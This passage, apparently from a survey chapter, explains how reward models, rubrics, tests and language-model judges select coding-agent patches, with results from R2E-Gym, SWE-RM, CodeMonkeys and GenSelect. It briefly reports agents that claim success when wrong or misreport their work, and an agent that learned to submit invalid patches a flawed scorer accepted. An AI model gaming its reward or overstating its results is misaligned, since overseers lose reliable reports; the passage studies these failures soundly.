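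In this experiment a patch had to pass every generated test. R2E-Gym instead counts the tests each patch passes, so a correct patch can fail one unreasonable test and still rank first.

One of the issues was that Caddy, a web server, failed to start when its configuration listed more than one default address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests required an error when the list was empty, so they rejected a correct patch. They also did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, so they accepted an incorrect patch. The issue report specifies neither behaviour, so a careful programmer could have written the same tests.

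### The agent's account of its own work

When Jain and colleagues trained a reward model on patches without the agent's trajectories, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The trajectories thus accounted for 5.2 of the 8.4 points that the reward model had gained over a single attempt, even though whether a patch fixes the issue doesn't depend on what the agent wrote while producing it.

The researchers then looked at which parts of a trajectory received the most attention, the weight a model gives to earlier text when it predicts the next token. They chose a wrong patch for SymPy, a Python mathematics library, that the reward model had judged correct. The two passages with the most attention were one that began "Great! The fix works" and a list in which the agent claimed to have reproduced the issue, handled edge cases and kept the code backward compatible.

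This is a single example, and high attention does not prove that a passage caused the verdict. When Jain and colleagues extended the analysis to the top four passages, one contained output from a script the agent had run, reporting success on two test cases. The reward model's attention therefore covered real test output as well as empty claims, but the agent's own check had missed the error too.

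An agent's claim of success is evidence only if agents make it more often when they are right. In the business-software tasks of *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), the agent almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong, so such a claim barely changes the odds that a patch is correct.

The rest of the trajectory can be much more informative. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own work with those of a separate judge that read the transcript. On a task where the transcript did not show the true result, the judge accepted 40% of the changes that made things worse, but it accepted none on a task where the transcript did show it. The agents' own verdicts were uninformative on both tasks.

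R2E-Gym also tested a third reward model, and selection with it solved 41.4% of the issues. Judging by its label, this model's input appears to have been the trajectory without the agent's thoughts. If so, adding commands and their outputs to the patch raised the share of issues solved by 3.8 points, and adding the thoughts raised it by only another 1.4. The thoughts mattered more for accuracy on individual trajectories, which was 68.0% with the patch alone, 68.8% for the third model and 71.8% with everything. The thoughts therefore seem to contain some useful information, though less than the drop from 42.8% with everything to 37.6% with the patch alone suggests.

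A model without suitable training can accept far too many failed attempts. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a Qwen3 model read over 43,000 trajectories before fine-tuning and recognised almost none of the failed ones as failures. Fine-tuning on labelled trajectories made it much less biased. A judge that can run commands can still be biased. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that an agent had worked in the right folder, but still marked the attempt as failed after the researchers added a false note saying an expert had judged it unsuccessful.

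One alternative is to use the agent's account as a list of claims to check. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) reports that correcting one important false claim before submission led the agent to fix the related defect in 89.0% of cases, typically by changing 13 lines. The paper recommends running the code to see whether it behaves as the agent describes. But most false claims never affect the patch, so a checker also has to identify the ones that do.

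*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) tests the account in another way. A model sees the patch and trajectory but not the issue, and infers what problem the agent was solving. The system then compares this description with the real issue, so a confident summary doesn't help if the agent fixed the wrong problem.

Reading the trajectory is also useful even when good tests exist. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that an agent can pass a test by taking a brittle shortcut or can misreport what it did, and that a reader of the full trajectory can see this. A scorer that reads only the patch would miss some of these problems.

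### Anthropic's scoring model

Anthropic used a similar combination for the "high compute" results it published in 2025. According to *Introducing Claude 4*, the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. It did not use the hidden tests. Anthropic described the same procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

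| Model | Standard SWE-bench Verified result | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

The procedure most resembles R2E-Gym's version with regression tests only, since Anthropic mentions no newly written tests in the selection step. The gains of 5 to 8 points are large for models that already solved over 70% of the issues. Anthropic did not report the number of attempts, the coverage or the scoring model's input, so readers cannot tell how close the selection came to a perfect choice, or how much of the gain came from the scoring model rather than the regression tests.

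Anthropic had earlier used a learned scoring model for science questions. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA with computation equivalent to 256 samples, and that the scoring model kept improving the results after majority voting had levelled off. Anthropic noted that customers could not use this parallel sampling in their version of the model.

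### Newer scorers and rubrics

R2E-Gym's reward model remained in use after stronger agents appeared. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used it as one of its scorers to choose among 32 attempts. It helped less in *SWE-World* (2026), which applied it to patches from a newer agent. There, using it to choose among eight attempts raised the share of issues solved from 55.0% to 59.4%, with little gain after the fifth attempt. A 32-billion-parameter scorer that predicts a test report without running the tests reached 68.2% on the same agent's patches.

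General-purpose judges can also miss much of the possible gain. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one patch per issue from each of three strong models. The models solved 76.1% of the issues on average, and at least one of the three patches was correct for 84.4%. When a language model chose among the patches, its choices solved 78.2%, which is a quarter of the possible gain over the average.

Part of the difficulty is that a judge who sees only the issue and the patch knows little about the surrounding code. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent inspect the codebase before scoring began and write a rubric, a checklist of about 20 requirements for a good fix. They cover where the patch makes changes, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids side effects such as weakened tests, and how the code should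 behave when it runs. Each requirement has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. A judge marks each one as met ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$), without running the patch, and the patch's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raghavendra and colleagues gave the judge the patch but not the trajectory, because R2E-Gym had shown that an agent's thoughts can influence a scorer too much.

They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified with 16 attempts per issue by two Qwen3 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, tests and comparison patches, and GPT-5 did any judging.

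| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge that reads the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric also cost less, at $0.29 per issue for all 16 patches compared with $0.52 for the tests. Writing rubrics from the issue report alone, without inspecting the codebase, lowered the results by 4.0 and 1.4 points.

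These gains depend on having a strong model write the rubrics. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own patches, the result fell to about 45%, below every method in the table except random choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 77.2% of the issues in a single attempt, by Anthropic's figures, so anyone who can use Claude to write rubrics would do better to have it fix the bugs directly, at least on this benchmark. Rubrics make more sense for training weaker models or for evaluating patches when no tests are available.

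Rubrics can also be too specific. For an issue about how SymPy reads expressions such as `1 < 2`, one requirement was to add a `visit_Compare` method to a particular class. A judge can check this easily, but a correct patch could solve the problem another way. For patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed requirements as useful criticism, such as a missed edge case, and 46% as unhelpful, for example because they were overly specific or redundant.

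Tests don't have this weakness if they check only behaviour, and they can catch errors that a reader misses. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a simple combination of rubrics and generated tests could select better patches than either alone, as R2E-Gym had found for a reward model and tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) cites DeepSWE as another system where combining the two kinds of scorer improved selection.

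In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid overly specific rubrics by asking for requirements that any correct solution could meet. They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems. On the 400 issues with both correct and wrong patches, the average AUC was 0.826, so a wrong patch would outrank a correct one for the same issue about one time in six. Correct patches that resembled the reference fix still scored higher than other correct patches.

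Some disagreements with the official tests came from faulty requirements or verdicts, and others from defects that stop the code from running but that the judge missed when reading it. Still others arose because the official tests did not match the issue. Gerek and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of difficult SWE-bench Verified issues, which found tests that rejected valid solutions because they enforced details of the reference fix or checked features the issue never mentioned.

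## What makes a reward model reliable for coding agents: SWE-RM

Developers use reward models for coding agents to choose among finished patches, as in R2E-Gym, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as AceCoder's scores did for short programs. In *SWE-RM*, Shum and colleagues found that a reward model can do well at selection and still cause training to fail. They compared two reward models that improved selection on SWE-bench Verified almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When one supplied the reward, the agent improved steadily. When the other did, training became unstable and eventually collapsed.

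Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, but in reinforcement learning every score counts. In its simplest form, the change to the agent's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i r_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $\tau_i$ and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the agent's probability of producing it. The gradient is the direction that makes the attempt more likely, and the score sets how far to move. Suppose four attempts at the same issue score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and only the first is correct. Selection returns the right patch. Training usually subtracts the group's average first, which leaves 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and −0.55, so it also makes two failed attempts more likely.

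Shum and colleagues therefore measured AUC and calibration as well. Model A's AUC was 0.095 higher than model B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. On eight randomly chosen issues, A gave consistently high scores to successful attempts and low scores to failed ones, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped.

### Working out a calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting attempts into bands by score. In each band $m$, it compares the average score with the share of attempts that are correct, then averages these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more attempts:

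$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\right|$$

Shum and colleagues used ten bands. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts that fall into only four.

| Average score | Attempts | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
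| 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.18. Most of it comes from the top band, where the scores are far too high. Changing the four scores to 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would reduce the ECE to zero without changing the order of the attempts. A scorer that gave all 100 attempts 0.44, the overall share correct, would also have an ECE of zero, but it couldn't rank the attempts.

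Shum and colleagues argue that both AUC and calibration matter for training, because a wrong attempt that outscores a correct one pushes the agent in the wrong direction, and a miscalibrated score makes the push too strong or too weak. The argument for AUC is stronger, because their training method subtracts the average reward of the attempts at the same issue and divides by the spread. If the score is the whole reward, adding 0.2 to every score or halving every score changes the calibration but not the training. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Before the Rollout Ends* that a shift shared by all attempts at an issue cancels out. Poor calibration does harm when it affects attempts at the same issue differently. Model B was worse on both measures, so the experiment cannot show how much calibration alone contributed.

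AUC can also mislead, because Shum and colleagues computed it over 16,000 attempts at 500 different issues. A reward model that only recognises easy issues gets a good AUC even if it cannot rank attempts at the same issue. This may be why an older reward model from the SWE-Gym project had almost the same AUC as the finished SWE-RM on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash (0.776 compared with 0.783) but was far worse at selecting attempts. The attempts it selected solved 51.2% of issues, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM.

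### What to train on

SWE-RM is a fine-tuned Qwen3 model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It reads the trajectory and patch and computes a score from the probabilities of YES and NO, as R2E-Gym's reward model does. The team collected over 400,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Max, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, of which about 100,000 were usable. They came from about 170 codebases, compared with 10 or 11 for earlier reward models of this kind. The team labeled the trajectories using test results and dropped issues that no attempt had solved, because their tests were often unfair or their descriptions incomplete.

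Whether extra candidates helped depended on the amount of training data. With more than 20,000 training examples, selection generally improved as the number of candidates grew. With fewer than 5,000, it could get worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar wrong attempt that scores high enough to be selected. Selection gained little from data beyond 25,000 examples, but calibration kept improving. A model trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000.

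Next, SWE-RM varied the ratio of correct to wrong examples while keeping the total fixed. "Solved" is the share of issues solved when the reward model chooses among 32 attempts.

| Correct : wrong | ECE, Flash | Solved, Flash | ECE, Max | Solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
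| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The ratio of correct to failed attempts in the training data has little effect on selection but a large effect on calibration. This is probably because a model trained mostly on failures underestimates the chance of success. Flash solves 51.6% of the issues in a single attempt, and Max solves 67.0%. Training data that is two-thirds correct roughly matches Max's success rate, so the best ratio might be quite different for an agent that rarely succeeds.

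The evidence for mixing sources is weaker. Training on attempts by both Claude and the agent under test gave the best AUC, but the resulting model was slightly worse at selecting among Max's attempts than models trained on either source alone. A model trained only on SWE-rebench tasks selected exactly as well as one trained on a mixture of three task collections (61.2% for Flash and 71.8% for Max). The model trained on the mixture was somewhat better calibrated, and mixing made a larger training set possible.

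These results suggest part of the reason model B did worse than model A. Both had 20,000 training examples. A's were two-thirds correct and came from several agents and collections, while B's were one-fifth correct and consisted of Claude's attempts on SWE-rebench. SWE-rebench was the best single source, so it is probably not the cause. The low share of correct examples could explain much of B's poor calibration. But no single choice changed AUC by as much as 0.04 in these tests, so most of the 0.095 gap between the models remains unexplained.

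The last choice was the reward model's context length. An attempt that exceeds this limit gets no score, so it can never be selected.

| Limit in tokens | Attempts the model can score | Issues solved, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

Most earlier reward models had a context limit of 32,000 tokens, and at that limit selection does hardly better than a single attempt by Max. The last doubling of the limit raised the result by seven issues, but only 0.5% more attempts fit within it, so part of that gain may be chance.

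### Selection results and a retest

The finished model beat every alternative that Shum and colleagues tried.

| Selection method, 32 attempts | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym reward model | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| Agentless tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE reward model | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

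Three of the older methods made Max's results worse than a single attempt. SWE-RM had an advantage here because its training data included attempts by both Flash and Max. On attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, which supplied no training data, SWE-RM led the next-best method by 4.2 points instead of about 7.

Yao and colleagues tested SWE-RM on newer models, using a different agent program and eight attempts per issue. They compared it with their own method, CER, and with rubrics like those Raghavendra and colleagues developed. CER scores unfinished attempts and continues only the promising ones. It writes a rubric for each issue and stage, using lessons from other issues whose outcomes are known. The last row is labeled "Best-of-N" in the original and appears to be coverage.

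| Method, 8 attempts | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Agentic rubrics | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| CER | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

SWE-RM still helped, but it achieved only 17% and 22% of the possible gain. On Nemotron it did slightly better with four attempts (62.2%) than with eight. The unfamiliar models and agent program may both have limited its gains. CER scored higher, but the comparison is not like for like, because CER influences which attempts the agent finishes and its lessons come from the same benchmark.

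### Adding the score to test results

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, with the result of running the tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the attempt solves the issue} \\ s & \text{if it finishes but fails} \\ s - 0.5 & \text{if it does not finish} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that fails the tests can never get a higher reward than one that passes, whatever their reward model scores. The reward model matters most when every attempt at an issue fails. With tests alone, all the finished attempts then get the same reward, their differences from the average are zero, and the agent learns nothing. If the reward model can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, its scores give them different rewards.

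A 30-billion-parameter agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with a reward combining SWE-RM's score and test results, and 51.8% when trained with test results alone, a difference of 15 issues. The agent made 16 attempts per problem in training and one attempt per issue in testing. Training with SWE-RM's score alone produced faster progress at first but a weaker final result than the combination. The pattern was similar on other benchmarks.

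| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The model in the last row was trained on only 5,000 examples. It selected about as well as the model it was compared with, but it had a lower AUC and worse calibration, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration either.

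*ExecuCritic* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training a calibrated scorer together with the coding model. With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 3.7 points higher on SWE-bench Lite than reinforcement learning with test rewards alone.

### A scorer that predicts the test report

*SWE-World* replaces the tests with a language model. Its 32-billion-parameter scorer reasons through what the code would do, writes a report of which tests would pass, and gives a verdict of 1 or 0. To select a patch, the system runs the scorer three times on each candidate and averages the verdicts. With eight attempts, this scorer raised the result from 55.0% to 68.2%, well ahead of R2E-Gym's reward model.

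That comparison is unfair because the scorer's prompt includes the hidden tests and the reference fix, with an instruction to compare the agent's patch with that fix. Neither is available for a new issue. The 68.2% therefore doesn't show how well such a scorer would work in ordinary use, and it can't be compared with SWE-RM's results. Even with this information, only 75.4% of the 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts were right in a separate test, and 22% of the patches it accepted were wrong.

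The scorer makes more sense for training an agent on past issues, where a reference fix exists and setting up every codebase to run its tests takes a lot of work. Reinforcement learning with simulated feedback raised the agent's score from 52.0% to 55.0%. The scorer's written reasoning was essential. In a comparison with 4,000 training examples, it raised the scorer's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When a scorer without reasoning supplied the reward, the agent's attempts abruptly became shorter after about 20 training steps, because the agent had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the scorer accepted.

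### Learning from what users keep

A patch can pass every test and still be one that a developer rewrites or throws away. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained scorers on 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, a coding agent. They split these into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent said it had finished. One measure of success was whether the project accepted the resulting pull request, a proposed change to the codebase. The other was code survival:

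$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment that remain in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the agent added or changed in the segment}}$$

Survival is the fraction of the agent's lines that remained, so if the agent wrote 40 lines and 30 remained, survival is 0.75. Only 4% of the segments had a survival figure. To learn from the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 label every segment for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a user's request to undo the work. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict these features and the outcome together.

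Scorers trained only on benchmark tasks predicted outcomes in real projects no better than chance. Their AUC was 0.45 for code survival and 0.48 for accepted pull requests, compared with up to 0.69 and 0.64 for scorers trained on real outcomes. Warning signs from benchmarks also predicted little in real use. Insufficient testing was associated with a success rate 21 points lower on SWE-bench but only 1 point lower in real projects, perhaps because users caught the errors.

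But the benchmark-only scorer was trained on just 4,238 trajectories. Shum and colleagues found that with training sets in this range, selection can get worse as candidates are added, and this scorer did worse than random choice even on SWE-bench. Its failure on real projects may therefore come from too little training data as well as the wrong kind.

The best scorer trained on user outcomes also helped choose between benchmark patches. Wang and colleagues pooled four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5 on each issue. On the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed, choosing an attempt with the scorer solved 73.8%, compared with 57.9% for choosing at random. Over all 500 issues, the gain is under 5 percentage points.

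Much of this gain probably comes from distinguishing Sonnet's attempts from Opus's. On such issues, the scorer gained 14.8 points with four attempts drawn from the mixed pool, but only 3.9 with four by Sonnet alone and 2.6 with four by Opus alone. In Yao and colleagues' retest, which used a different agent program, the OpenHands scorer did no better than random choice for Nemotron and 2.5 points worse than random choice for Qwen.

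### What SWE-bench Verified can still measure

Most of these comparisons rely on SWE-bench Verified, which by late 2026 barely separates the strongest models. The top score of 97.0% listed by Vals AI leaves only 15 issues unsolved, and many of the solved ones have faulty tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 issues that o3 had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one issue, the task was to make a Python tool read type hints, but the tests failed unless the patch defined a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue.

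That makes about 82 faulty issues, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that scores 97% must have solved at least 67 of the 82, although OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Memorization is one explanation, since GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some issues when OpenAI probed them.

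The benchmark remains more useful for comparing scorers on weaker agents. In Yao and colleagues' retest, a perfect choice scored 14 to 18 points higher than a random one. But a scorer loses credit for correctly approving a valid patch if a faulty test rejects that patch. A scorer built on a model that was trained on the reference fixes may also do better on this benchmark than on new code.

Open scorers miss most of the possible gain, even with mid-sized agents. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, a 32-billion-parameter agent solved 60.1% of issues with one attempt, and at least one of its 32 attempts succeeded on 79.8%. Using each of four open scorers to choose among attempts raised the solve rate to between 63.8% and 64.6%.

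For stronger models the gains can be smaller still. Wang and colleagues gained 2.6 points for Opus 4.5, but only on issues where some of its attempts succeeded and others failed. There were at most 148 of these, so the gain over the whole benchmark was less than 1 point. A scorer trained on code survival without the 24 features did 8.1 points worse than a random choice on the same model's attempts. Anthropic gained more, 4.8 points for Sonnet 4.5, by combining regression tests with a private scoring model. For a model that already solves 97% of SWE-bench Verified, even a perfect choice could add only 3 points, so the benchmark can no longer show whether reranking helps the best models. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions.

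## Asking a language model to choose: CodeMonkeys and GenSelect

SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 labelled attempts. A developer can avoid such training by putting the candidate programs in a prompt and asking a language model which is best. How well this works depends partly on how many programs are in the prompt and whether the model can run them.

### What it costs to compare sixteen programs

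A language model can grade the candidate programs for a task separately, compare them in pairs, or judge them all in a single prompt. Pairwise comparisons can be organized into several kinds of tournament. A knockout eliminates the loser of each comparison, while a round robin compares every program with every other. In a Swiss tournament, no program is eliminated, and each round pairs programs with similar results so far.

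| Procedure | Calls | Program texts read | Rounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade each alone | 16 | 16 | 1 | Many ties, and nothing to compare a program with |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 | One wrong verdict can eliminate the best program |
| Swiss tournament | 16 to 48 | 32 to 96 | Several | Most pairs never meet |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 | 1 | Cost grows with the square of the number of programs |
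| Whole list | 1 | 16 | 1 | Everything must fit in one prompt, and one verdict decides |

A knockout takes little compute, but it is slow because only calls in the same round can run at the same time. Judging each pair in both orders guards against bias toward whichever program comes first, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

If only one of the 16 programs is correct and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 80% of the time, it wins all four of its knockout matches 41% of the time. In a round robin it wins about 12 of its 15 matches, while the average wrong program wins about 7, so it can lose a few matches and still finish first. Filtering the candidates first can reduce the number of comparisons. In the procedure that Sunkaraneni and colleagues describe, only candidates that pass a first round of accept-or-reject verdicts enter the round robin. If eight of the 16 pass, the round robin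 takes 28 comparisons instead of 120.

Repeating a comparison can also help. If each vote is independent and favours the correct program with probability $\tfrac12 + \sigma$, the majority of $r$ votes is wrong with probability at most

$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

If a judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine of its answers is right 73% of the time, and over 101 answers about 98%. As with a panel of judges, voting only helps on pairs where the judge is right more often than wrong.

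*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model grading one program at a time tends to overrate plausible but wrong ones. It instead uses a Swiss tournament, in which the model rates both programs in a pair from 1 to 10. Each match is weighted by the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum, so a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. For example, a program that wins one match 9 to 2 and loses two matches 5 to 6 has a weighted win rate of 78%. Every program first gets a minimum number of matches, and the remaining matches pair programs with similar scores, where the order is least certain. On programming and mathematics benchmarks, the tournament improved results by up to 10% over grading each candidate separately.

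However, grading answers sometimes works better than comparing them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 choose between answers to chat prompts. With two answers, comparing them achieved 61.2% of the possible gain over a random choice, and grading them achieved 21.1%, mainly because 60% of the grades were tied. With four answers, grading achieved 79.8% and a full round robin of comparisons achieved 68.6%, and grading used half as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini also did better with grades. The four-answer tests are weaker evidence than the two-answer test because they covered only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini, while the two-answer test used 7,000 pairs.

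Comparing candidates takes the fewest model calls when the judge reads the whole list at once. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *GenSelect* on 256 contest mathematics problems, with 64 solutions to each by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Only about 16 solutions fit in QwQ's prompt, so the model picked a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then chose among the four winners. That takes five calls in two rounds, while a knockout between pairs takes 63 calls in six rounds.

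The list method solved 72.1% of the problems, compared with 69.1% when QwQ graded each solution separately and 68.4% for a majority vote. Repeating the whole procedure eight times and taking a vote raised the result to 73.4%. Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have solved 85.2%. Groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 all gave between 72.1% and 72.6%, so the larger groups, which take less compute, did about as well. But QwQ read summaries of the solutions, which is riskier for programs because a summary can leave out the one line that is wrong.

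### CodeMonkeys: a vote, then an agent

Long patches to a large codebase are difficult to compare by reading alone. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, used tests to shorten the list and then let the selecting model run more tests of its own. Several of the researchers had also worked on Large Language Monkeys. The new system handles each issue in four steps:

1. A cheap model reads every Python file outside the test folders and picks out the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks these, and all later attempts share the result.
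2. Claude writes a test script that should report failure while the bug exists and success once it is gone. It then writes an edit to the codebase, runs the script before and after the edit, and revises either of them, for up to eight rounds. Ten independent runs produce ten edits and ten scripts.
3. The system runs every script on every edit and keeps the three edits that pass the most scripts. If edits are tied, the shorter one goes through.
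4. A selecting agent, also Claude, reads the issue, the three edits and the files they change. It writes a script to tell the edits apart and sees the output for each edit and for the original code. It then either writes another script or makes its choice.

As an example of the last step, suppose the three finalists for the second-largest number are A, which is correct, C, which doesn't remove duplicates, and D, which fails on negative numbers. A script that runs them on [5, 5, 3] prints 3 for A and D and 5 for C. Another that runs them on [−1, −2] prints −2 for A and C and 0 for D. The scripts show the agent where the programs differ, but it still has to work out from the request which output is right.

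Ehrlich and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones on the same ten edits for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Selection method | Issues solved | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% | 0% |
| Model reads all ten edits | 52.0% | 26% |
| Vote by the ten scripts | 53.0% | 30% |
| Vote, then model reads the top three | 55.6% | 41% |
| Vote, then agent tests the top three | 57.4% | 48% |
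| Perfect choice (coverage) | 69.8% | 100% |

Having the model read all ten edits and choose one worked about as well as the vote, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Jain and colleagues later found the same benefit from combining a reward model with tests. Letting the agent run its own scripts solved nine more issues. The system still returned a wrong edit, or none, on 62 issues for which one of its ten edits was correct. It didn't use the codebases' existing regression tests, which later proved valuable in R2E-Gym.

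The whole run cost about $2,292, or $4.58 per issue. The final selection step accounted for only 5.8% of that, but the vote also depends on the ten scripts, and writing their first drafts took another 19%. Claude also uses the scripts to debug its edits. Ehrlich and colleagues found that spending the same money on longer attempts or on additional attempts gave similar coverage. Each additional attempt adds another edit to choose from, so only a single long attempt would avoid the selection step.

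The same agent was less effective at choosing between different systems' work. Ehrlich and colleagues pooled CodeMonkeys' final edits with those of the four leading systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the time, and the agent chose among them without a vote to shorten the list first. At least one of the five edits was correct for 80.8% of problems. A random choice would have solved 60.9%, and the agent solved 66.2%, which is 27% of the possible gain over random choice.

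When candidates come from several systems, the fairest baseline for selection is the best single system, because a user could run that system every time. The best of the five solved 62.8%, so selection added 3.4 points. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, selection added only 1.4 points over Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models that wrote the patches. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was older than all three.

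### Training a small model to pick from a list

GenSelect needs a model that reasons well about long lists, and such models take a lot of compute to run. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, to do the same job.

The untrained model first wrote solutions to mathematics and programming problems. An automatic checker labelled the mathematics answers, and unit tests labelled the programs. Each training example is a problem with a list of up to 16 of these solutions, of which at least one and at most half are correct. The upper limit matters because a random pick from a list of mostly correct solutions would usually earn the reward.

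The model reads the list, reasons about it and gives the number of the solution it prefers. Reinforcement learning rewards it when that solution is correct. Training doesn't require written explanations of why one solution is better, or running any new code, because the labels already exist. The researchers trained one selector on mathematics and another on code.

The table shows the results with eight candidates per problem, all by the original Qwen3-1.7B. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests.

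| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | Not applicable |
| 1.7B, prompted only | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B, trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 1.7B, trained on code | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| 8B, prompted only | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
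| Perfect choice (coverage) | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

Training made the small model nearly as good at choosing mathematics solutions as a model almost five times its size without that training. The trained model beat majority voting by 11.3 percentage points on HMMT, but by less than 2 points, or about half a problem, on each 30-problem AIME contest. The selector trained on code did worse than majority voting on both AIME contests.

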